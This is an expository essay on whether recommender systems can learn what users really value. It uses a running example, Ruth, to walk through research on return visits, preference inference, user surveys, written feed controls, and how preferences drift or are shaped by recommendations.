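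People can overuse apps and still be better off with them than without them. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, and cite estimates that the platforms' total benefits to users are far larger. Among people paid to cut back, self-reported well-being rose by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and happiness and anxiety did not change significantly.

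Setting a time limit is also behaviour, so behaviour can reveal that a person has conflicting desires if she has the right options. But to conclude that the limit expresses Ruth's preference and the scrolling is a lapse, we must again assume that one counts more than the other. The experiment defines a self-control problem as using an app more than one would have chosen in advance, which gives priority to the choice made in advance.

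### Learning from return visits

In the two-selves model, people whose sessions have become worthless keep scrolling for a while but eventually stop opening the app. Whether they come back might therefore be a better sign of value than how long they stay. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper by researchers at Meta, turn this idea into a method. They assume that moreish sessions and valuable sessions both make a user more likely to return, but that the effect of moreishness fades sooner. The rate at which she returns at a given moment is

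μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is her basic rate of visiting, the sum runs over her past sessions, and s is the time since each session. The parameter α₁ is how moreish a session was for her, and α₂ is how valuable it was. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

In the simulations, the impulsive term decays at rate β₁ = 4 and the value term at rate β₂ = 1. Immediately after a session that was equally moreish and valuable, with both α's at 0.25, the impulsive term adds 1.00 to the rate and the value term adds 0.25. After one unit of time, say a day, they add 0.02 and 0.09. If Ruth comes back within the hour, impulse is the more likely reason, but if she comes back the next day, it is more likely because she got something out of the session. By comparing when she returns after sessions with different content, the system can learn two profiles of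 her, one for what hooks her and one for what she values.

*System-2 Recommenders* proves that, if people behave as the model assumes, enough data will recover both profiles uniquely. In simulations, ranking items by the value profile achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by the sum of the two profiles, a stand-in for engagement, achieved about half that, even when impulse and value were only slightly opposed.

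This improves on using session length, but it needs a lot of data. One of the tests used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from a single simulated user. At ten sessions a day, Ruth would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. A platform could pool the records of similar users, but it would first have to decide which users are similar to her.

The proof also depends on the two effects fading at different speeds. In simulations where the speeds were equal, the method separated the profiles poorly. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of the model, which may be a problem because habit can have lasting effects too. In the screen-time experiment, a three-week change in use still affected people's behaviour weeks later. The proof also requires that the content of a session not depend on when the user previously visited, a condition that a feed updated after every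 visit will often break. *System-2 Recommenders* concedes that some users may keep returning even though the app does nothing for their long-term goals. It cites evidence that utility and long-term retention tend to go together, which would make return visits a better rough guide than engagement even where the model is wrong in detail.

### What it costs a user to steer the feed

Ruth could try to teach the system what she values by skipping gossip clips. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, her impulsive self determines how long she stays with it, and the platform tries to maximise the time she spends on it.

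Suppose a bread lesson is worth 10 to Ruth and a gossip clip is worth 8, but gossip holds her attention for longer. Most other users like gossip, so the platform shows it by default. To change this, Ruth has to refuse a clip that she would have got something out of, and her reward comes only later. If she values a reward one recommendation ahead at γ times a reward now, refusing pays when 10γ is greater than 8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. It must be longer than

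value of bread / (value of bread − value of gossip) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5

She would need a horizon of only 1.25 if gossip were worth 2 to her, but 20 if it were worth 9.5. The closer the tempting item is in value to the better one, the more patience she needs to get the better one, although less is then at stake with each recommendation. A user whose horizon is too short gives in and watches all the gossip she gets. Her record of accepted recommendations then looks like that of a user who prefers gossip, so the platform has no reason to change anything.

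A button for expressing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. With the button, Ruth can send her message and still watch some of the gossip. The required horizon becomes

(B − (kG − c)) / (B − G)

where B and G are the values of bread and gossip, c is the cost of pressing the button, and k is the time that bread holds her as a fraction of the time that gossip does. If c is 1 and gossip holds her twice as long, this comes to (10 − (4 − 1))/2 = 3.5 instead of 5.

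Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the platform knows how each type of user behaves. A platform without that knowledge might misread a strategic refusal. When Ruth skips the clip to get more bread lessons, the platform might conclude that she would not have enjoyed it. She may also have to start again when her aims change. Shirali gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working and later, when relaxing, wants a favourite singer whose songs are too distracting for work.

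### Any behaviour fits any preference

Each of these models starts from an account of how a person's wants produce her behaviour, such as two selves taking turns. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without knowing such an account in advance. They describe a person with two components. A reward function represents what she wants. A "planner" turns her wants into actions, and it includes all her reasoning, habits, biases and weaknesses:

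planner(reward function) = behaviour

The observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both the reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the most favourable case, in which the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could add nothing. They prove that even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants.

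Suppose that at one in the morning Ruth keeps watching while the app shows her gossip, but puts the phone down when it shows her a lesson on baking bread. Her behaviour has three possible explanations.

| What Ruth wants | How she turns wants into actions | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To do exactly what she does | She always takes the best option | Watches gossip, stops at bread |
| To avoid exactly what she does | She always takes the worst option | Watches gossip, stops at bread |
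| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine, whatever she wants | Watches gossip, stops at bread |

If the first explanation is right, the app should show her more gossip. If the second is right, it should immediately stop showing her gossip. If the third is right, it makes no difference to her whether the app shows gossip or not. All three predict the same response to every video at every hour, so no further click could be evidence for one over the others.

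Most people would reject all three and say that Ruth wants to sleep but can't resist gossip late at night. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations that scientists often use to rule out contrived ones, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it. Any explanation that predicts Ruth's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines to that program, so all three are among the simplest possible.

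The common-sense explanation needs more detail, including how strongly gossip attracts Ruth, how this changes with the hour and her tiredness, and which of her choices are free of it. Her behaviour doesn't determine any of these. Every sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and her planner pursues the opposite of what she wants. It predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple.

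Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the contrived explanations are close to the simplest, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex, and they support this with examples of how intricate human bias is. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's irrationality would need to include details like that.

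The theorem is more damaging to the hopeful argument than anything in the two-selves model. Ruth's session lengths weren't enough to show what she wanted, but her return visits might have supplied the missing information. Under the theorem, an observer who knows every fact about her behaviour, including when she would return, still can't tell what she wants.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

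Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that, with a few modest assumptions about how people err, the rest can be inferred from data. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which wants are plausible, and observation alone can't supply them.

A common assumption is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. In the standard version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Suppose Ruth watches gossip instead of going to sleep on 90 nights out of 100. The odds are 9 to 1, so under this assumption gossip is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than sleep. The assumption rules out all three contrived explanations, but it gives the wrong answer if her mistakes are systematic. If gossip has a late-night pull of 3 on the same scale that isn't part of its value to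 her, sleep is actually worth 0.8 more to her than gossip. More nights of the same data would not reveal the pull.

An analyst could estimate the pull by looking at what Ruth chooses when she isn't under its influence, for example whether she sets a time limit at breakfast. This assumes that her choices at breakfast reflect her wants better than her choices at one in the morning. Many people would accept that assumption, which is far weaker than assuming she never errs. But someone who thinks Ruth is most anxious and conventional at breakfast could reject it, and nothing in her clicks would prove them wrong.

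Anwar and colleagues rely on a similar assumption to separate the value a user gets from an item, which they call enrichment, from its immediate appeal, which they call temptation. They treat both choices and ratings as mixtures of the two. Suppose enrichment has a weight of 0.3 and temptation 0.7 in Ruth's choices, while in her ratings the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
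|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread lesson | 8 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Gossip clip | 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 4.0 |

Ruth picks the gossip clip but rates the bread lesson higher. Given the weights, a system could calculate both underlying values from the two scores. In tests on simulated data and on film ratings from MovieLens, this method did better than recommenders that did not account for temptation.

However, the same scores fit the opposite interpretation, in which gossip enriches Ruth and bread merely tempts her. All four scores stay the same if we swap the enrichment and temptation columns and give enrichment a weight of 0.7 in choices and 0.2 in ratings. Anwar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that ratings depend more on enrichment than choices do, because people usually think more carefully when rating. That assumption is plausible for most people, though perhaps less so for someone who rates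 bread lessons highly because she likes to think of herself as a baker.

Designers who simulate users have to make such judgements too. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, trained a recommender with one part that promotes engagement and another that discourages long sessions. It reduced addiction-like behaviour in simulated users who acted partly out of habit and partly in pursuit of goals. The researchers could tell which behaviour was addiction-like because they had decided in advance which states of the simulated world were healthy.

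One objection to the theorem is that people seem to do what it rules out. Ruth's friends can often tell when she is enjoying herself and when she can't stop, and they usually agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation alone. This supports the hopeful view, since engineers could try to give a recommender the same assumptions. A language model trained on large amounts of human writing has probably absorbed many of them already.

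The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment on choices between gambles in which people disagreed about what was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. One of Ruth's friends may see an hour of gossip at midnight as a lapse, while another may see it as a well-earned rest. A recommender with human assumptions would still have to choose between these interpretations.

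Evidence about how Ruth reaches her decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to please him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action, but an observer who could follow her reasoning would know which one she had. With a human, that would require understanding her brain well enough to say which process represents which thought.

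It is much easier to ask Ruth what she wanted. If she says she wanted to sleep, most people would take that as better evidence than her clicks. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is also behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner would produce those words. Her words favour one explanation only if people usually know roughly what they want and mean what they say. This assumption is more familiar than any estimate of how strongly gossip attracts her at one in the morning. Researchers can partly test it, for instance by showing less gossip to people who say they want less and then asking whether they are glad, though this test also relies on what people say.

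## What asking users adds, and where it fails

A platform can ask Ruth whether she valued a gossip clip. Her answer could show what her viewing record can't, such as whether she liked the clip or watched it in spite of herself. But she may see hundreds of videos a day and will answer questions about very few of them. Chen and colleagues report that MovieLens members ignored 98.8 percent of the 3.0 million prompts that asked them about films on the site's homepage. Any platform that relies on asking has to infer from a small number of answers what everyone else would have said.

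### From a few answers to a score for every video

In January 2026, Meta described how it surveys viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. For its User True Interest Survey, Meta picks viewing sessions at random each day and asks the viewer, on a scale from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Engineers reduce each answer to yes or no and weight the answers to correct for how they drew the sample and for people who didn't reply.

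Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users of an app see a gossip clip and are asked whether it matches their interests. Of the heavy users, 100 reply and 60 say yes. Of the light users, 20 reply and 6 say yes. The raw share is 66 out of 120, or 55 percent. Because the two groups are the same size, an engineer would weight them equally, averaging 60 percent and 30 percent to get 45 percent. This works if the light users who replied resemble those who didn't. If people in both groups reply mainly when a clip has annoyed them, 45 percent is too low, and weighting by app use won't fix it.

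To extend the answers to everyone else, Meta trained a small additional model. Its inputs include the forecasts that the main ranking model already makes, such as how likely a user is to press "like", and its output is the probability that she would say the video matches her interests. In a simplified version with invented weights, the log-odds of a yes might be

−0.6 + 12 × probability of a like − 0.5 × expected minutes watched

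Ruth's app predicted a 0.20 chance that she would "like" the bread lesson and 0.8 minutes of watching, which gives log-odds of 1.4, or an 80 percent chance that she would answer yes if surveyed. For the gossip clip, with a 0.05 chance of a "like" and 1.2 expected minutes, the chance of a yes is 35 percent. The app can estimate Ruth's answers without asking her because its weights come from other viewers' answers. Those viewers tended to say yes to videos they were likely to "like" and no to videos they were only likely to keep watching. If Ruth loves gossip but never presses "like", the model's estimates for her will be wrong, and her reply to one survey would be only one of the thousands of answers used to set the weights.

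Meta compared the model with its earlier rules for guessing interests from behaviour. Precision, the share of videos marked as a match that viewers also called a match, rose from 48.3 to 63.2 percent. Recall, the share of viewers' matches that the method found, rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 59.5 to 71.5 percent. These figures imply that viewers called about 39 percent of the videos a match.

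| | Earlier rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as a match, and the viewer agrees | 178 | 260 |
| Marked as a match, but the viewer disagrees | 191 | 151 |
| Matches that the method missed | 215 | 133 |
| Total errors | 406 | 284 |

A method that never marked anything as a match would have made 393 errors, and the earlier rules did slightly worse. The survey answers therefore helped considerably, although viewers still disagreed with more than a third of the matches the new model picked. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.84 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

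Meta gives videos with a high predicted match a "modest boost" and demotes those with a low one. In Ruth's app, the gossip clip scored 4.23 and the bread lesson 3.76, so an adjustment of less than 0.47 would leave the gossip clip on top even if the survey model predicted her answers with certainty.

"True interest" in this system means that the viewer would rate the video highly on the survey. That rating is closer to what Ruth wants than watch time is. But she could truthfully say that celebrity gossip matches her interests a great deal and still wish she had gone to bed.

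### Choosing a question by whether people come back

Different questions measure different things, so a platform needs a way to choose among them. *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta study, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, compared three. One asked how well a video matched the viewer's interests, another whether it had been worth their time, and the third how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The researchers collected almost 200,000 answers in 18 countries. They asked about randomly chosen videos, including ones that people had skipped, and weighted the answers by age, region, time on the platform and level of activity.

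They judged the questions by how well the answers predicted whether someone would come back the next day. A model given people's past behaviour but not their answers was right 78.0 percent of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83.0 percent. Adding the answer about time well spent left it at 78.0 percent, and adding the answer about interests raised it to 78.2 percent, but neither was a significant improvement.

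Bakhshi and colleagues then made the question about returning part of the ranking. They trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video, boosted videos when the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, and demoted them when it was below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent, and use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6 percent.

Choosing questions by how well their answers predict who returns favours answers that agree with what people go on to do. A question about returning therefore has an obvious advantage. Suppose Ruth says that a gossip clip was not worth her time, but comes back the next evening for more. Her answer did not help predict her return, so it was useless by this test. But if the platform asks users in order to find out where their behaviour misleads, it needs answers like hers. And when she says she is very likely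 to return, she may be describing a habit she would like to break.

The method may still serve users better than ranking by watch time. People complained less about what they saw, and their answers about returning correlated fairly well (0.63) with their answers about time well spent. Return visits may also be a better sign of value than long sessions, as Agarwal and colleagues argued with their model of two selves. But that depends on assumptions about why people return, which the survey doesn't test. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a next-day forecast and a two-week experiment don't establish that users benefit in the longer run.

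### When answers and engagement disagree

Whereas the Meta studies used surveys to improve a feed, Milli and colleagues used one to find out whether people wanted what a feed was already showing them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm had selected for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked questions about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

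People rated the tweets that the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random tweet from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, people rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, which corresponds to the algorithm's tweet being rated higher about 45 times in 100. The political tweets that the algorithm chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and reading them left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

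When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about individual tweets, they found hardly any overall preference for tweets from the algorithmic feed over those from the chronological one, and users preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. A revealed-preference theorist would have concluded that users prefer the algorithmic feed, because Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with it.

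They then simulated a feed based on the answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets that attacked the reader's own side. A supporter of one party would have seen fewer tweets from the other party's supporters, but about as many attacks on those supporters as before. The new feed also made no significant difference to how people felt about either side.

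The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, and the engagement algorithm had picked half of them. People might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained more of them. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side. The selected tweets were rated just as highly, because the tie-break only chose between tweets that people had scored equally. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating twenty tweets in a row may have tired some of them.

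Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Facebook by Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), *Automating Automaticity*. On Facebook, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own group, defined by race or religion, than ranking by stated preferences did. Agan and colleagues attribute this to biases in quick, automatic behaviour that people don't endorse when they stop to think. Milli and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Twitter, and suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly deliberate.

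People may also be more reluctant to admit favouring their own race, even to themselves, than to admit favouring their own party. If so, the Facebook answers partly reflect how people would like to be, and a feed based on those answers would serve an ideal that people don't fully live by. The two studies can't distinguish considered preferences from flattering answers. They do show that asking people doesn't reliably make a feed more open to other groups. That isn't a failure if the aim is only to give people what they want, since many apparently want to hear less from their political opponents.

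### What people know about things they haven't seen

Surveys usually ask about items that people have already watched, but a platform could also ask Ruth in advance how much she expects to like something. This works surprisingly well for films, given that people are often poor at predicting their own enjoyment. Chen and colleagues compared members' forecasts for films they had not seen with the ratings they later gave, and found a correlation of 0.69. The correlation was only 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions for the same films, and 0.59 for the best recommender the researchers trained. Adding the member's forecast to all the information available to the recommenders cut the average squared error by 26 percent.

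One explanation is that the member knows things that never reach the platform. She may have disliked the trailer, or heard about the film from a friend whose taste she trusts. This knowledge seems to be specific to the film, because summaries of her earlier forecasts about other films could not replace her forecast for this one. The recommender systems did as well as people or better on old films with many ratings. There was also no statistically significant difference between people and the recommenders that the researchers trained in how well they ranked one member's films, but MovieLens's own predictions were clearly worse at this.

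Only 551 of 26,020 forecasts were followed by a usable rating, mostly for films that members expected to enjoy. Members might also have rated films in line with their own forecasts. To check this, Chen and colleagues looked at films that members had rated long before and then reported as unseen. Forecasts for these films correlated at 0.67 with the old ratings, which the forecasts could not have influenced.

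These results don't solve the problem of options people have never come across, because MovieLens supplied the title and poster of each film. Ruth may judge fairly well whether she would enjoy a jazz concert once someone suggests it, but she can't ask for jazz if she has never heard of it. A recommender with data on what similar people enjoy can suggest it to her, then use her reaction to correct itself.

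Written descriptions combine well with behavioural data for a similar reason. Cruz and colleagues compared predictions from interaction records with predictions from free-form text about people's tastes. Text did substantially better when the system had little history, and remained competitive as histories grew. The best predictions came from simple combinations of text, interactions and a table of features that a language model had extracted from the text. *Textual User Taste* (2026) also treats written profiles and behavioural data as complementary, in systems already serving users. Adding text would not help so consistently if behaviour contained everything worth knowing about a person's taste.

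### Telling the feed what to show

Since 2025, several large platforms have let people correct their feeds in words. Instagram began testing Your Algorithm, a control for its Reels videos, in October 2025 and later extended it to its Explore page and main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Users see a list of topics that Meta's AI has inferred from their activity, and they can remove topics or add others. In October 2026, Facebook added a chatbot prompt for the same purpose (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*).

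A request such as "more baking, less gossip" has to affect a ranking formula made of forecasts and weights. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add one more term:

score = engagement score + w × fit between the item and the request

Researchers had a language model judge how well films matched 220,000 simulated preferences, then trained a faster model to imitate those judgements. They tested it with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, who each spent eight minutes using ordinary filters and eight using both filters and written requests. Satisfaction with the recommendations was 5.7 out of 7 with requests and 4.9 without. The share of recommendations that people marked as interesting did not change significantly, but the share they had already seen fell from 15 percent to 5 percent. Some participants deliberately kept their requests vague so that the system could surprise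 them, which suggests that people can use written requests to look for things they can't name. The group was small and keen on film, so its members may be more patient with such requests than most people.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind Your Algorithm and reports a much larger test of it, in which 393 users checked 7,261 inferred interests and called about 88.5 percent accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent came from content they had viewed without interest, and 29 percent had been passing interests. These errors are hard to find in viewing data, but a user reading a list of inferred interests can spot them in seconds.

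The feed also responds to requests. On average, users received a matching video the same day for 79.6 percent of the interests they added. They liked 11.55 percent of recommendations that matched a declared interest and 9.90 percent of the others. Yet they spent 10 percent less time on the matching ones and were slightly more likely to skip them within three seconds.

People may be asking for what they would like to enjoy, and pressing "like" out of approval before moving on to something easier. If so, Ruth's request for bread lessons resembles the copy of *Lawrence of Arabia* that was returned unwatched. But a system that has only just learned of her interest may also know too little to choose the right lessons, and an independent check found that about 13 percent of the matching videos were off topic. Guo and colleagues compared different videos without assigning them at random, so differences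 between the videos could also explain part of the gap. Whichever explanation is right, a platform that ranks mainly by watch time would count the requested videos as worse.

### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Suppose Ruth asks for more baking and less gossip. In the CTRL-Rec formula, let w be 1, and let the bread lesson fit her request perfectly (1) and the gossip clip not at all (0). The bread lesson then scores 4.76 and the gossip clip 4.23. Two days later, she watches several gossip clips to the end. If this raises the gossip clip's engagement score to 5.00, the clip ranks first again, even though she has not withdrawn her request.

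*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the illness keeps appearing in the reader's feed. If the platform treats a request to stop as just one more signal, the reader can't know when the request will stop working. Trattner thinks an explicit pause or removal should last as long as the platform said it would, whatever the user watches in the meantime, while a softer "show less" may adapt to her behaviour.

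Platforms differ in how much weight they give a user's request and how long it lasts. Meta combines instructions on Facebook with its existing signals, Trattner reports, and TikTok's topic controls reduce a subject without eliminating it. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, a written request lasts three days, a limit that PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* links to short-lived interests such as live events. In the system Guo and colleagues describe, a user's additions and removals take priority over anything the system infers later and last until she changes them. A removed topic can still reappear if the system fails to recognise a video that belongs to it. An improved filter reduced same-day reappearances by 11.8 percent.

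A permanent instruction may also stop reflecting what the user wants. Ruth might ban gossip in January, then become fascinated by a singer's divorce in June, having forgotten the ban. Her later viewing could be the lapse she was trying to prevent or a real change of mind, and the platform can't tell which from the viewing record. It could ask her whether the ban still stands, but she may find the question tiresome.

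Many users never give any instructions. Carroll and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use existing controls, and that these controls often have little effect when used. Asking also favors users with the time and confidence to maintain good instructions, since others get whatever the platform infers. Trattner says better controls are no substitute for safe defaults.

### Agents that discuss preferences with users

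A conversation could make some of this easier. If Ruth says she wants less gossip, an agent built on a language model could ask whether she means always or only late at night, and whether news about her favourite singer counts. The agent could also do the translation. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) asked people to describe in their own words which roles they would like, and a language model turned the descriptions into numerical preferences that a matching procedure could use.

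Lazar (2024), in *Frontier AI Ethics*, proposes agents of this kind, which he calls "Attention Guardians". He argues that conventional recommenders collect so much data because they can't assess what a video is about or why Ruth might value it, so they rely on what millions of other people did with it. A language model can assess the content directly and learn Ruth's values by discussing them with her. It therefore wouldn't need behavioural data, and the large platforms that hold that data wouldn't have to run it. An independent agent could then work for Ruth and protect her attention.

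Lazar and colleagues make the case at greater length, presenting the approach as a remedy for the surveillance, concentrated power and loss of user agency they see in current recommenders. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024), another version of the paper, adds that such models can explain what they have inferred about a user, which traditional recommenders struggle to do. Ruth could then object to a mistaken inference before it shaped her feed.

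The argument is stronger on privacy and power than on accuracy. Cruz and colleagues got their best predictions by combining text with behaviour, and an agent that only talks to Ruth would have no behavioural data. It would also depend on her account of herself. If she describes the keen baker she would like to be, the agent has no record of skipped bread lessons that might lead it to ask again. Ruth could share such a record with an agent she trusted, but the agent would then be using behavioural data.

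Conversation doesn't guarantee independence either. More than a billion people use Meta AI every month, and since December 2025 the company has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalise content and advertisements (Meta, 2025). So what Ruth tells an assistant can become another input to the feed she is complaining about. Lazar expects the major platforms to block independent agents from browsing on users' behalf. He sees more promise in social networks built on open protocols, where no single company controls access to the posts.

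Even an independent agent would sometimes ask Ruth about things she had never considered, and she might form a preference only while answering.

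## How preferences change, with and without the recommender

The third premise of the hopeful argument is that a recommender can keep up with people's preferences as they change. Some of Ruth's tastes would change even if she never opened the app again, and the app can detect those changes only through her behaviour. Other tastes change because of what the app has shown her. Its predictions can then become more accurate because Ruth has come to match her profile, even if the profile was wrong at first.

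### Changes the recommender doesn't cause

People tire of things. A song Ruth loves in March may irritate her by May, and she may love it again after a summer without it. Preferences also change as people learn. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), an economics paper, starts from the observation that people often need to experience something before they know whether they value it. If Ruth has never heard jazz, she may have no preference about it to infer. Events change preferences too. If her son develops a nut allergy, she will want different recipes by the end of the week. Some interests end with the event that prompted them, as in Trattner's example of a friend's illness.

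People often expect to change less than they do. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 7,130 adults to name their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. Some said whether each answer had been different ten years earlier, and others predicted whether it would be different ten years later. The psychologists compared predictions at each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. People predicted less change than the older group remembered. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

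In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 now to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform in the coming week. The payments were hypothetical, but the difference suggests that people overestimate how long their tastes will last.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the research relied on people's memories of their past selves. Quoidbach and colleagues had checked once against tracked change, using 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. In the researchers' own sample, agreement with current personality was 0.51 for the personality people remembered having and 0.65 for the personality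 they predicted. The memories therefore implied about the right amount of change, while the predictions implied too little.

That check covered personality, and the evidence about tastes is weaker. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* reports that people underestimated change in 90 to 100 percent of comparisons for personality, but in only 37.5 percent for leisure, engagement and social life. The pattern may also depend on culture. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change in the future than they remembered from the past, while Chinese participants expected about as much.

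If Ruth does underestimate how much she will change, asking her won't fully solve the problem of keeping up.

### How far a profile lags behind

A system that learns from the past needs some way to discount old evidence. The simplest is the learning rule that adjusted Ruth's profile after she watched the gossip clip:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (latest reading − old estimate)

The step size a determines how quickly the system forgets. Suppose the app estimates Ruth's liking for gossip in stars, and each reading is off by about one star in either direction. A large step size lets the estimate follow a real change quickly, but also makes it jump with every chance fluctuation. If σ is the typical error in a reading and τ is the typical amount by which her taste drifts between videos, the average squared error of the estimate is

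aσ²/(2 − a) + τ²/(a(2 − a))

The first term is the error from reacting to noise, which grows with the step size, and the second is the error from lagging behind changes in the user's preferences, which shrinks as the step size grows. The last column of the table assumes a drift of 0.1 stars between videos, or about one star over a hundred videos.

| Step size | Videos needed to absorb 90% of a sudden change | Typical error, stable taste | Typical error, drifting taste |
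|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 114 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The slowest setting is best if Ruth's taste is stable, and the middle one is best if it drifts. She may have both kinds of taste at once, such as a lasting interest in bread and a week's interest in a singer's divorce. A platform can keep a slow profile and a fast one, but it must then decide how much weight to give each when they conflict.

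The problem is easier when readings are frequent. Ruth can watch 22 short videos in ten minutes, but at one film a fortnight, 22 films would take her ten months. The hopeful view is therefore more plausible for apps like TikTok than for film services.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) measured the lag on a real platform. Bots logged in to YouTube accounts replayed the viewing histories of real people who watched a lot of far-right news, then switched to the history of someone who watched moderate content. Within about 30 videos, the suggestions beside each video were indistinguishable from those a moderate viewer would get. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still showed a small share of far-right videos after 90. It took even longer to adjust when the bots had watched 120 videos before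 switching instead of 30. The bots got through months of viewing in two or three days, so these results measure the lag in videos watched and may not show how it would develop over weeks.

### How recommendations change what people like

People often come to like things more simply because they encounter them repeatedly, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) simulates users with this tendency. The stronger the tendency, the more they engaged, especially when the recommender rarely showed anything but its highest-scoring items. Engagement rose because the users' tastes had changed, and the paper raises the question of whether engagement is a valid measure for people whose preferences change. In another version, simulated users came to like an item more when it was better than they expected. As their expectations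 rose, the surprise faded, and a slight disappointment could lower their liking again.

Exposure also affects what people can learn about their own tastes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* points out that playlists and product pairings determine which things people encounter together. This can introduce people to things they would have overlooked, but can also slow their learning about what they like. Suppose a playlist always puts jazz between two of Ruth's favourite songs. She may enjoy the playlist without finding out whether she would choose jazz by itself.

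Seeing a predicted rating can also influence how people rate an item. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies of this effect. In 2003, Dan Cosley and others had MovieLens members re-rate films while looking at predicted ratings, some of which the researchers had raised or lowered. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and others showed people artificially high or low predictions in laboratory experiments, then asked for their ratings. In both studies, people's ratings moved towards the predictions they saw, an effect known as anchoring.

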